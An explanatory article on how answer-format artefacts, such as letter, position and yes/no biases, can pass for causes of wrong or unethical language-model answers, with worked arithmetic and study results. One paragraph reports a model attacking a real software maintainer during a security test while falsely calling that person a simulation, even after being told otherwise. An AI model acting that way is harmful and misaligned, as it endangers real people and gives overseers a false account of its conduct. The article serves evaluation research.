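# Answer-format artefacts mistaken for causes of wrong or unethical model answers

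## What is an answer-format artefact, and how can it pass for a cause?

An answer-format artefact is a change in a language model's test score caused by how the tester presents a question or reads the answer, rather than by what the question asks. Suppose a tester swaps two options in a multiple-choice question, so that the right answer is labelled B instead of A. If the model now gets the question wrong, the layout caused the error, because the question itself hasn't changed.

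Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Researchers test them with many questions, both to count the bad answers and to explain them. The explanation matters in practice because more training data may help a model that lacks a fact, but will do little for one that can state the fact and still agrees with a mistaken user. To look for the explanation, researchers can write a separate group of questions for each suspected reason and compare how often the model fails in each group. If an artefact affects one group more than another, its effect will then look like a difference between the reasons.

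In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "artefact" from psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. It means a finding that the measuring instrument itself produces.

### The parts of a test item

In an example test item, a shop assistant notices that a customer has paid twice, and the model must choose what the shop assistant should do. Option A is to keep quiet, and option B is to return the money. The test scores "keep quiet" as unethical, so it is the *bad option*. In a test of knowledge, the bad option would be a wrong answer.

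Each option has a content (its text), a *label* (the symbol that names it, such as A, B, 1 or 2) and a *position* (its place in the printed list). A label usually corresponds to a position, since A is normally listed first. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled the answer options in a widely used exam for language models. They left the letters in alphabetical order and moved only the contents, so every content that moved changed both its label and its position. They reasoned that a test-taker who knows the answer should pick it whatever its letter.

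The *readout* is the step that turns a model's output into an answer, which is then scored. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a common readout records the option letter with the highest probability. Other testers let the model write a reply, then use a text pattern to find the letter or have a *judge model*, a second language model, classify the reply. Each item also has a tag that the model never sees, its *cause category*, which groups it with other items that someone wrote to provoke bad answers for the same reason.

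### What researchers blame bad answers on

The *cause* of a bad answer is the reason a researcher gives for it. The usual candidates are that the model lacks knowledge, misreads the question, defers to the user or has an unethical preference.

Missing knowledge is the simplest cause of wrong answers. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the same 100 exam questions in several languages. It got 73% right in English and 52% in Japanese, so it evidently could not use in Japanese some of the knowledge it had in English.

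*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of misreading from a distribution contract. The contract defines "Trademarks" narrowly, as the names in one exhibit, and requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model was asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that is not in the exhibit. When it saw only the reporting clause, it took "Trademarks" in the usual broad sense and answered wrongly. It answered correctly when it was also shown the definition.

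Deference means giving way. In Pokharel and Agrawal's experiment, the user objected to the model's answer with a line such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" but offered no new facts, and the models often dropped correct answers.

An unethical preference is the most serious charge and the hardest to establish, because the other causes have to be ruled out first. During a security test in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked the real maintainer of a piece of software while stating that this person was a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that the model sometimes attacked, and gave the same excuse, even after investigators had told it explicitly that the maintainer was real and off limits, which makes a misreading a less likely explanation. The investigators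 think "motivated reasoning" is likely, which is closer to a bad preference than to a mistake.

Different causes can produce the same recorded answer, so researchers need more than one answer per question to tell them apart. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model gives a different answer when it is not under pressure to deceive. Pokharel and Agrawal likewise ask each question twice, first without pressure and then with it, and sort each trial by whether the first answer was right and whether the model kept it. Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, changed its answer in 65% of trials on a set of common misconceptions. In most of those trials its first answer was already wrong, so the pressure was not overriding knowledge. Qwen changed 52% of its answers on the exam questions, and more than half of the answers it changed had been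 right.

These methods clearly improve on a single score, but they still compare recorded answers with each other. If the layout or the readout biases one of the two answers, the diagnosis will be biased too.

### Why the recorded answer is not simply the model's choice

A recorded answer depends on the model's disposition (what it would choose based on the contents alone), how the question is presented, and how the answer is read out. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) traces this point to survey science, which has long treated a recorded answer as the joint product of the respondent and the questionnaire.

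How much presentation can affect answers depends on the model and the test. Schwager and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models while the models played one of five personas, which were supposed to determine the answers. They also varied the instruction, the phrasing of the persona and the questionnaire item, and the symbols for the options, none of which should have mattered. For a substantial share of items, these variations explained more of the spread in the answers than the personas did. This result does not carry over directly to the strongest systems of 2026, because the models were small (at most 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the personas mattered more in the larger models tested.

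The way answers are scored can also produce an artefact. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked the same science questions using 12 differently worded templates. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a judge model scored the written replies instead, accuracy hardly changed. Someone who saw only the probability-based scores might have concluded that the model's grasp of science depended on the phrasing.

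### Noise, constant bias and confounding

Only some errors of this kind produce a false cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separates errors that belong to one question, such as confusing phrasing, from errors of circumstance, such as a tired participant. Averaging many questions about the same trait should cancel errors that differ between questions and keep the signal the questions share. But if the questions in a category also share an error, that error stays in the average.

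Epidemiologists have precise terms for this. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes random error, which shrinks as a study grows, from systematic error, which would remain even in an infinitely large study. Systematic misclassification usually makes a real difference look smaller if it is equally likely in the groups being compared, but it can create a difference where none exists if it is more likely in one group.

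For example, a model might take a test with two options per item and two cause categories, "values" and "knowledge". On 80% of the items in each category, it decides by content and picks the bad option 10% of the time. On the other 20%, it picks whichever option is labelled A. The test's writer put the bad option at A in 80% of the "values" items and 30% of the "knowledge" items.

For "values", the items decided by content contribute 0.80 × 0.10 = 8 percentage points of bad answers and the items decided by letter contribute 0.20 × 0.80 = 16 points, for a total of 24%. For "knowledge", the items decided by content again contribute 8 points and those decided by letter contribute 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 points, for a total of 14%. A researcher would report that the model fails on values far more often than on knowledge, even though its disposition is the same in both.

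Let *s* be the share of items the model decides by letter, *c* the rate of bad choices on the rest, and *a* the share of items with the bad option at A. The bad-answer rate is then (1 − *s*)*c* + *sa*. If two categories have the same *s* and *c*, their bad-answer rates differ by *s* times the gap in *a*, which here is 0.20 × 0.50, or ten percentage points. The table shows different possibilities for the 20% of items that the model does not decide by content.

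| On the remaining 20% of items | "Values" | "Knowledge" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model guesses at random (noise) | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| Model picks A; bad option at A in 80% of both categories (constant bias) | 24% | 24% | 0 |
| Model picks A; bad option at A in 80% and 30% (confounded bias) | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| Model picks A; bad option at A in 50% of both (balanced) | 18% | 18% | 0 |

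Noise and a constant bias both shift the overall level without separating the categories. To produce a false difference between categories, the bias has to vary with the category, which statisticians call confounding. A bigger test does not remove this difference and makes it look more certain. With 100 items per category, the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 5.5 points and might be attributed to chance. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls below 2 points, and the false difference looks beyond doubt.

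Uneven placement can also hide a real difference. If, among the items it decides by content, the model picked the bad option in 22.5% of "knowledge" items, more than twice its rate for "values" items, the uneven placement would give both categories an overall rate of 24%.

Balancing the positions removes the false difference, but the measured rate still includes answers driven by the letter. Of the 18 percentage points in the last row, 8 come from content and 10 from the letter A. Reading 18% as the rate at which the model prefers the bad option would nearly double the true figure of 10%. The balanced rate also depends on how many options the test offers. With four options instead of two, the bad option would be at A in a quarter of the balanced items instead of half, and the same model would score 13%.

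All this assumes that the categories are otherwise alike, and real ones may not be. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found that answers change with the order of the options mostly where the model's two leading options are close in probability. If "knowledge" items are harder than "values" items, the letter will decide more of them. If it decides 30% of the "knowledge" items and 10% of the "values" items, a perfectly balanced test gives 22% for "knowledge" and 14% for "values". That gap reflects the model's uncertainty, not a difference in what it picks when it goes by content.

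Uneven placement can occur without anyone planning it. Researchers increasingly use language models to write test items, and Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and Google's Gemini models at B or C, while almost all of them underused D. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o placed around 80% of correct answers at B or C. A team that used one model to write its "values" items and another to write its "knowledge" items would build the confound into the test without noticing.

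A similar artefact has appeared in comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. With the options in their printed order, the models seemed to answer very differently. All of them leaned towards or away from the letter A, to different degrees. Once the researchers averaged over the possible orders, most of the differences between the models disappeared, and the models without instruction training came close to spreading their answers evenly over the options. A reader could have taken the original differences as evidence of which people each model represents, when they mostly reflected the models' letter preferences.

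### An old problem in surveys

Survey researchers found these effects in people decades earlier. *It Depends How You Ask*, a figure in a Macmillan textbook, describes an experiment that Rugg published in 1941. Far more Americans declined to "allow" public speeches against democracy than agreed to "forbid" them, though the two answers mean the same thing. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 1984) collected more than 200 such experiments. Order effects in people can be small. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) found an average shift of 2.2 points towards the option read last, across 548 experiments in Gallup telephone polls. The human results are a poor guide to the size or direction of the effects in models. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like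 response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for five well-known survey effects, and none of the models reproduced the human pattern. The models' answers also shifted in response to typing errors that don't change people's answers.

### Where artefacts enter

Artefacts can enter at several points between question and score. The worked example involves two of them, the label and the position of the bad option. The response words are another source. Huang points out that in a yes/no question the verdict, the word "yes" and its position coincide, so a pull towards any one of them looks like a moral judgment. Artefacts can also come from the wording of the question and the set of options, including whether there are options at all. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that measured safety moved by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks tested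 when the same items appeared as open questions instead of multiple choice. That gap includes the effect of the different scoring each format needs.

The remaining two come after the model has replied. Answer extraction can miss a right answer or record one that the model did not give. Where a model may decline to answer, the *refusal classifier*, the rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as declining, also makes errors. Gringras rescored the replies with a simple keyword rule instead of a judge model. Under that rule, four of five findings would have been spurious, reversed or too large.

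## How do an option's letter and position pull the answer?

A model can favour an option because of its label, such as A (*label bias*), or because of its place in the list, such as the top (*position bias*). An ordinary test can't separate the two, because A always comes first and D last. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because replacing the letters with dashes removes label bias but not position bias.

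### Moving every correct answer to one letter

The best-known demonstration is *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which tested 20 models on three benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers moved the correct option to A in every question, ran the test, and then did the same for B, C and D. A model that goes by content alone should get the same score every time.

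| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Original order | Correct answer always at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When every correct answer was moved to A, LLaMA 30B overtook GPT-3.5, which had been 14 points ahead in the original order. Falcon was biased towards D instead. Models from one family, trained on the same data, were not all biased towards the same letter, which is evidence against the explanation that one letter is right more often in the training data. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from a mixture of training data, model size and training settings.

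The moved answers reveal a pull but not its source, since letter and position moved together. To find the source, the researchers ran two ablations, experiments that remove or scramble one ingredient to see what it contributes:

- They shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter could now stand anywhere, so a pure position bias would no longer favour any letter. Whatever imbalance between letters remained had to come from the letters.
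- They removed the letters and asked for the option itself. Whatever imbalance remained had to come from position.

### RStd, and what the ablations found

To compare these runs, Zheng and colleagues introduced *RStd*, the standard deviation of recalls. The recall of a letter is the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct option carries that letter. RStd measures how much these accuracies vary, and it is zero when the model is equally accurate for every letter. LLaMA 30B's accuracies with the correct answer at A, B, C and D average 53.4%, and they differ from that average by 14.8, 0.7, −3.3 and −12.2 points. The square root of the average squared difference is 9.7 points, which is LLaMA 30B's RStd. GPT-3.5's RStd is 4.8 points.

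GPT-3.5's RStd on MMLU was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the corresponding figures were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. Most of the imbalance therefore depended on the letters. Using other ordered symbols didn't remove it, as RStd on MMLU was 3.8 with the labels 1 to 4 and 6.8 with lower-case letters.

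Removing the letters also changes how the answer is read. GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option, while for the open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the full option texts, adjusted for length. Some of the drop in RStd could come from that change. Shuffling the letters keeps the reading method the same and supports the same conclusion, though the odd-looking lists lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU by about three points.

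The result also didn't hold for every model. LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B stayed markedly uneven without letters. Two Llama 2 models became slightly more uneven on MMLU and ARC, as would be expected if label bias and position bias had been partly cancelling each other. Label bias was the larger problem for most of these 2023 models, and position bias was real but irregular.

### Questions with no meaningful answer

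In a real exam, knowledge and bias both contribute to the score. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) removed the effect of knowledge in *ABCD* with a test called NonsenseQA. Each of its 1,000 questions consists of five to twenty random words, followed by four options of one to six random words each. The researchers picked the "correct" option at random, so a model should be right 25% of the time.

They gave the test to 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and put five solved examples before each question. When the models answered by letter in the usual way, some scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

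A fixed preference for one letter cannot produce such averages. The researchers also ran four versions of the test in which every correct answer was at A, at B, and so on. A model that always picks A would score 100% in one of these versions and zero in the other three, which averages to 25%. To do better, a model needs a clue to where the correct answers are. It could find one in the solved examples, because the researchers had moved the correct answers there as well. Some models used this clue openly. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning.

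Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with dashes, asked for the full text of the chosen option, and matched the reply to the list of options with a similarity program. Several models' scores fell close to 25%, while others still scored around 50%. Dashes don't distinguish the options, so those models were probably still copying the position of the correct answer in the examples.

NonsenseQA scores therefore mix the effects of label, position and copied patterns, so a high score does not measure a model's built-in preference for A. The scores do show that solved examples can create a bias the model would not otherwise have. Zheng and colleagues had found a similar effect in LLaMA 30B, which avoided C with no examples and favoured it after five. If a tester uses one set of examples for "values" items and another for "knowledge" items, the model's letter bias may differ between the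 two categories.

### Two models with the same score

A tester without an answer key can still count how often a model picks each letter. In October 2026, Ok and colleagues gave a short proof that the unevenness of these counts is the product of two simpler quantities, as long as the tester balances the order of the options.

A question with *K* options can be shown to the model *K* times, once per rotation, so that each option's content appears once at every letter. With four options, each content appears once at A, once at B, once at C and once at D. A question is *stable* if the model chooses the same content in every rotation, and *flipping* if the chosen content changes.

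One of their examples shows why testers have to compare the content of the answers, not the letters. Microsoft's small model Phi-3 mini had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. It answered A in all four rotations of the options. A was "heat" in the original order and something else in each of the others, so the question flips. A tester who used only the original order would have credited the model with knowing the answer.

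Now count the letters. A stable question adds exactly one answer to each letter, because its chosen content visits every letter once. Stable questions therefore cannot make the counts uneven. Let *F* be the *flip rate*, the share of questions that flip. Let *g* be the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on a given letter, and *f* the share of all answers on that letter. Then

*f* = (1 − *F*) × 1/*K* + *F* × *g*

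The first term comes from the stable questions and the second from the flipping ones. Subtracting 1/*K*, the share that an even spread would give, leaves

*f* − 1/*K* = *F* × (*g* − 1/*K*)

At every letter, the overall deviation from an even spread is the flipping questions' deviation multiplied by *F*. Taking the standard deviation (SD) over the letters gives the identity:

SD(*f*) = *F* × SD(*g*)

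SD(*g*) is the *positional skew*, which measures how unevenly the flipping answers are spread. The table applies the identity to two invented models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 60% |
| Flipping answers at A / B / C / D | 55 / 15 / 15 / 15% | about 35 / 22 / 22 / 22% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| All answers at A / B / C / D | 31 / 23 / 23 / 23% | 31 / 23 / 23 / 23% |
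| Flip rate × positional skew | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Models X and Y both pick A 31% of the time, and counting how often they pick each letter would not distinguish them. Model X rarely changes its answer, but when it does, it strongly favours A. Model Y changes its answer on most questions but favours A only slightly.

How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose the bad option in each question is a random one of the four. If the tester moves all the bad options from B to A, Model X's bad-answer rate rises by 0.20 × (0.55 − 0.15), or 8 percentage points, and Model Y's rises by 0.60 × (0.35 − 0.217), also 8 points. Careless placement would therefore create the same false gap between cause categories in both models. But a researcher who diagnoses causes question by question, for example by comparing an answer given under pressure with one given without it, faces a much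 greater risk of error with Model Y, because changing the order alone can change its answer on 60% of questions.

A model's bad-answer rates in any two rotations also can't differ by more than the flip rate, because a stable question gets a bad answer in every rotation or in none. When the tester computes RStd over balanced orders, it equals the flip rate times the spread, across the letters, of the model's accuracy on the flipping questions.

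The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model flips its answer. It also doesn't separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, because the letters stay in alphabetical order. Separating the two still takes experiments like the letter shuffling done in 2023.

### What the flip rate and the skew track

Ok and colleagues measured both quantities for 41 open models, counting different versions of the same model separately. The models came from seven families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The 12 benchmarks had two, four or ten options per question. The researchers took each model's answer to be the letter it was most likely to output first.

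The more accurate a model was on a benchmark, the less it flipped. Across all model-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95. The correlation between accuracy and positional skew was only −0.33.

Some of the link between flips and accuracy is automatic. Every question on which a model flips yields at least one wrong answer, so a model that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 40% of them. This limit disappears when accuracy on four-option questions is 75% or lower, but the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

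Flips are strongly linked to close calls. In a random pair of one flipping question and one stable question, the flipping question has the smaller gap in probability between its two leading options about 85% of the time. The radiator question was a close call. In two of the rotations that Phi-3 mini got wrong, "heat" had 44% of the probability and the option at A had 56%.

The pattern also held among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation. The gaps tended to be smaller when the wrong answer changed between rotations than when it stayed the same. A wrong answer that stays the same in every rotation is a better candidate for a real misconception, or a real preference, than one that depends on the order of the options. Ok and colleagues claim only that uncertainty and flips occur together, not that uncertainty causes the flips.

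The positional skew reflects a model's letter preferences. The researchers estimated these preferences on 5% of the questions and compared them with the flipping answers in the rest. On four-option questions, those answers leaned strongly towards the letters the model was estimated to favour. Statistical corrections for letter preference, such as Zheng and colleagues' PriDe, therefore reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged.

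A single score that combines the flip rate with the unevenness of the letter counts can mislead, because the two can move in opposite directions. The researchers compared base models with versions of them that had received further training, for example to follow instructions. In about one in six of the comparisons where both changes were statistically clear, one measure rose while the other fell. Usually the trained version flipped less often but favoured certain letters more strongly when it did.

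Rotations also miss some flips. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and rotation uses only four of them. Eight of the models were tested on four benchmarks with all 24 orders. Their average flip rate was 38% over the rotations and 47% over all 24 orders, so rotations give only a lower bound on the flip rate.

### Four models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured both flip rate and RStd in two small commercial models and two small open ones, using 1,140 MMLU questions and all 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions. They rotated the options and had each model answer once with a letter only and once after brief step-by-step reasoning. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for letter-only answers and the figure after it is for answers with reasoning.

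| | MMLU: flip rate (%) | MMLU: RStd (points) | ARC: flip rate (%) | ARC: RStd (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3 → 13.1 | 2.0 → 0.6 | 6.1 → 3.8 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5 → 21.3 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 8.4 → 11.0 | 0.7 → 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 → 33.8 | 2.3 → 3.6 | 14.2 → 14.9 | 0.9 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7 → 53.3 | 5.6 → 0.8 | 30.0 → 31.2 | 2.3 → 1.4 |

All four models flipped far less often on ARC-Challenge, where they were also more accurate. This fits the correlation that Ok and colleagues found, and it means a tester can't assume that a model's flip rate on one test will hold on another.

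Reasoning helped GPT-4.1 mini on both benchmarks. It made no clear difference to Claude Haiku's flip rate on MMLU and raised it slightly on ARC-Challenge. With reasoning, Llama's accuracy on MMLU became almost the same at every letter, but it still changed its answer on more than half of the questions, so a tester who looked only at RStd would have wrongly concluded that reasoning had fixed the problem.

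Claude Haiku shows a similar split without reasoning. It flipped on more than a fifth of the MMLU questions, but its RStd was only 0.4 points, so the flips barely favoured any letter. This could happen because order affects each question differently, or because the model's answers vary from run to run. Hanna and Feng set the temperature, which controls random variation, to zero. But they warn that models running on a company's servers may still vary, and they checked this on only 100 questions per benchmark.

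The researchers also had the models write a free answer before seeing the options and then pick the closest option. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU fell to 12.6%, with no clear change in accuracy. Part of that fall comes from the design, because the researchers kept the free answer fixed and rotated the options only for the matching step. For Qwen on ARC-Challenge, the same method raised the flip rate to 20% and lowered accuracy by about five points.

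In the most extreme version, a text-similarity program did the matching. The order of the options could then no longer affect the answers, so the flip rate was zero. But accuracy on MMLU fell to between 37% and 47%, which shows that a stable test can still record the wrong answers.

### Uneven accuracy without position bias

Accuracy can also differ between letters when the model has no position bias. Hanna and Feng found a clear case with a method that shows the model one option at a time. The model rates each option from 0 to 100, and the option with the highest rating counts as its answer. The prompts contain no list or letters, so neither label nor position can affect the ratings.

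Even so, GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered only 77.4% of the MMLU questions whose answer was D in the original list, compared with 83.5 to 86.6% for the other letters. Its RStd was 3.2 points, higher than the 2.0 when it could see the list.

Some options, such as "all of the above", refer to the others, so a model cannot judge them when it is shown them alone. Such an option was the correct answer to 41 questions, and it was option D in 37 of them. Excluding these questions raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy at D to 82.6% and removed most of the apparent position bias.

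The confusion arises because RStd computed from a single option order compares different questions at each letter. The questions with a correct answer at D may be harder than those with a correct answer at A, for reasons unrelated to the letter. Rotating the options solves this for ordinary questions, because each question's correct answer then appears once at every letter. Rotation doesn't work as simply for questions with "all of the above", because that option refers to nothing when it comes first.

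### Newer commercial models

Ok and colleagues also tested three of OpenAI's 2026 models on 535 MMLU questions from five subjects. These models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers repeated one of the option orders to see how often the answer changed when nothing else did.

| | Flip rate over four orders | Answer changed when the same order was repeated | Answer changed between two different orders |
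|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The last two columns give a fairer comparison than the flip rate, which looks high for GPT-6 Luna at 34%, because each column compares two answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, a new order changed the answer about as often as a repeat in the same order. The order made a clear difference only for GPT-6 Luna, of about four percentage points. The researchers detected no lean towards any letter in any of the three models.

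Most of the flips in these models may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. That would be less of a problem for a tester than a steady lean, since random variation alone does not produce a false difference between categories. But the evidence comes from three models from one company, answering exam questions with a single letter, so it can't show that order has stopped mattering in general.

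### Moral questions

All of these figures come from tests of knowledge, reasoning or common sense, or from nonsense items. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effects in questions about morals. Their benchmark has 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition, and the model has to pick each story's moral from five options. On half of the stories, they compared how often four models chose each position with how often the correct moral was there.

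Llama 3.3 70B chose the second option 25.5% of the time, although that option was correct in 21.2% of cases. DeepSeek V3 chose the last option 14.3% of the time, although it was correct in 20.2%. GPT-4o chose each position about equally often. The Llama and DeepSeek patterns persisted when numbers replaced the letters. This fits position bias better than a bias towards a particular letter, although a model could in principle favour both "B" and "2".

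These effects are modest, and the sample is small. With about 350 stories, chance alone moves a share of 20% by around two points, so DeepSeek's gap of six points is firmer evidence than Llama's gap of four. The researchers also used a single shuffled order, which is not enough to calculate a flip rate.

Finding the moral of a fable is not a close test of values, because a model could understand the story well and still choose badly when asked how to act. But if DeepSeek V3 avoided the last option as much in questions about conduct, a test that always listed the unethical option last would make the model look more ethical than it is.

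## What does a yes or no to a moral question measure?

Many tests of a model's values have no lettered options and ask for a yes or a no. This format has its own artefact. A model asked whether it approves of an act, and separately whether it opposes the act, often answers yes to both or no to both.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. In the first of four studies, the models and 285 Americans answered 22 realistic dilemmas. On the 13 moral dilemmas, the models chose inaction more often than people did. That result is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that answers "no" to "Do you step in?" may be favouring inaction or just the word "no".

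In the second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. The models still leaned towards inaction, but most of them also leaned towards "no", whatever it meant. GPT-4o was the exception, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on it. People's yes-no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points, while the four models' ranged from 9.8 to 33.7.

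Dolan reported in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) that, in the fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had a strong yes-no bias, while the version without chatbot training did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that chatbot training is the likely source of the bias, though this comparison covers only one family of models.

The "no" may reflect a bias towards that answer rather than moral caution. Yes-no biases also appear on questions of logic, where there is nothing to be cautious about. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some current models strongly favoured "yes" and others strongly favoured "no".

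If a test asks each question only once, a cause category whose bad answer is usually "no" will look worse than it is, as "values" did in the earlier worked example.

### Three explanations for the same "no"

Suppose a model answers "no" to "Do you approve of this? Answer yes or no", and "no" again when "oppose" replaces "approve". At least three different pulls could explain this:

- The model favours the word "no".
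- It favours the option that comes last, and "no" comes last in "yes or no".
- It favours the negative verdict, which means rejecting whatever the question proposes, in any words.

Reversing the question changes what "no" implies about the act, but "no" is still the same word, still comes last and still rejects the proposal. The reversal can therefore show that something besides the model's view affected the answer, but not whether it was the word, its position or a tendency to reject proposals. These causes need different remedies. For example, changing the order of the options doesn't correct a preference for a word.

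### Separating the word from its position

Huang used 20 dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others, in a crossed design, where each factor varies independently of the others. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps the rule. Between June and August 2026, ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 1.35 million prompts. Huang tested most of the models with several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

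The basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in a single word, "approve" or "oppose". Let *p*₊ be the share of answers that endorse the greater-good course when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the share that endorse it when "no" does. Then

stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Stance and bias both run from −1 to +1. A model that goes only by content endorses the course equally often in both questions, so its bias is zero. A model that always answers "no" has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1, which gives a stance of 0 and a bias of −1. If a model endorses the course 30% of the time in the first question and 90% in the second, its stance is +0.2 and its bias is −0.6. A tester who asked only one question would have reported strong opposition or strong support, depending on which question it was.

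Huang then asked each pair in both printed orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". When "yes" comes first, a pull towards the word "yes" and a pull towards the first option work in the same direction. When "no" comes first, they work against each other:

bias with "yes" first = word + position

bias with "no" first = word − position

The word term is therefore half the sum of the two biases, and the position term is half their difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, the bias was −0.908 with "yes" first, and the reported terms imply −0.484 with "no" first. This gives

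word = ½ × (−0.908 − 0.484) = −0.696

position = ½ × (−0.908 + 0.484) = −0.212

Most of the bias favoured the word "no", and the rest favoured the option listed last. Balancing the order of the options would have removed less than a quarter of the bias. The exact sizes of these two effects are uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of four questions produced four readable answers.

A model might also answer "no" to both proposals simply because it neither approves nor opposes. Huang accepts that yes-or-no answers can't fully exclude this. But a neutral model should still reject both proposals when letters replace "yes" and "no", and Sonnet 4.5 didn't. On the 11 dilemmas with enough readable answers, it showed no clear preference for either verdict.

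The position pull can change direction with the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured the first option when it answered "yes" or "no" and the second when it answered with letters. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a larger reversal in GPT-5 mini, where order shifted answers by 23 percentage points towards the last option in yes-or-no questions and by 16 points towards the first when the model restated its view in an open-ended answer. A tester therefore can't measure the position pull in one format and subtract it from results in another.

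### Verdict attachment

The word term is itself ambiguous, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang told the models to answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. The two verbs, the two ways of assigning the letters and the two printed orders give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each question.

In half of the eight versions, each letter means "yes", "yes" comes first, and "yes" favours the greater good, with each of these balanced separately. A model that answers only by content should therefore choose "yes" half the time, whatever its moral views. *Verdict attachment* measures how far a model departs from that half, and is calculated as twice its share of "yes" answers, minus one.

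OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, nearly passes the simple reversal test. Its bias with "yes" first was −0.08, with an interval that includes zero. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, so it affirmed in about 71% of its answers. The attachment remained when numerals, signs or words replaced the letters. Claude Sonnet 5's attachment was +0.26 with reasoning off. An audit that only reversed the questions would have ranked Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model and Luna as one of the best.

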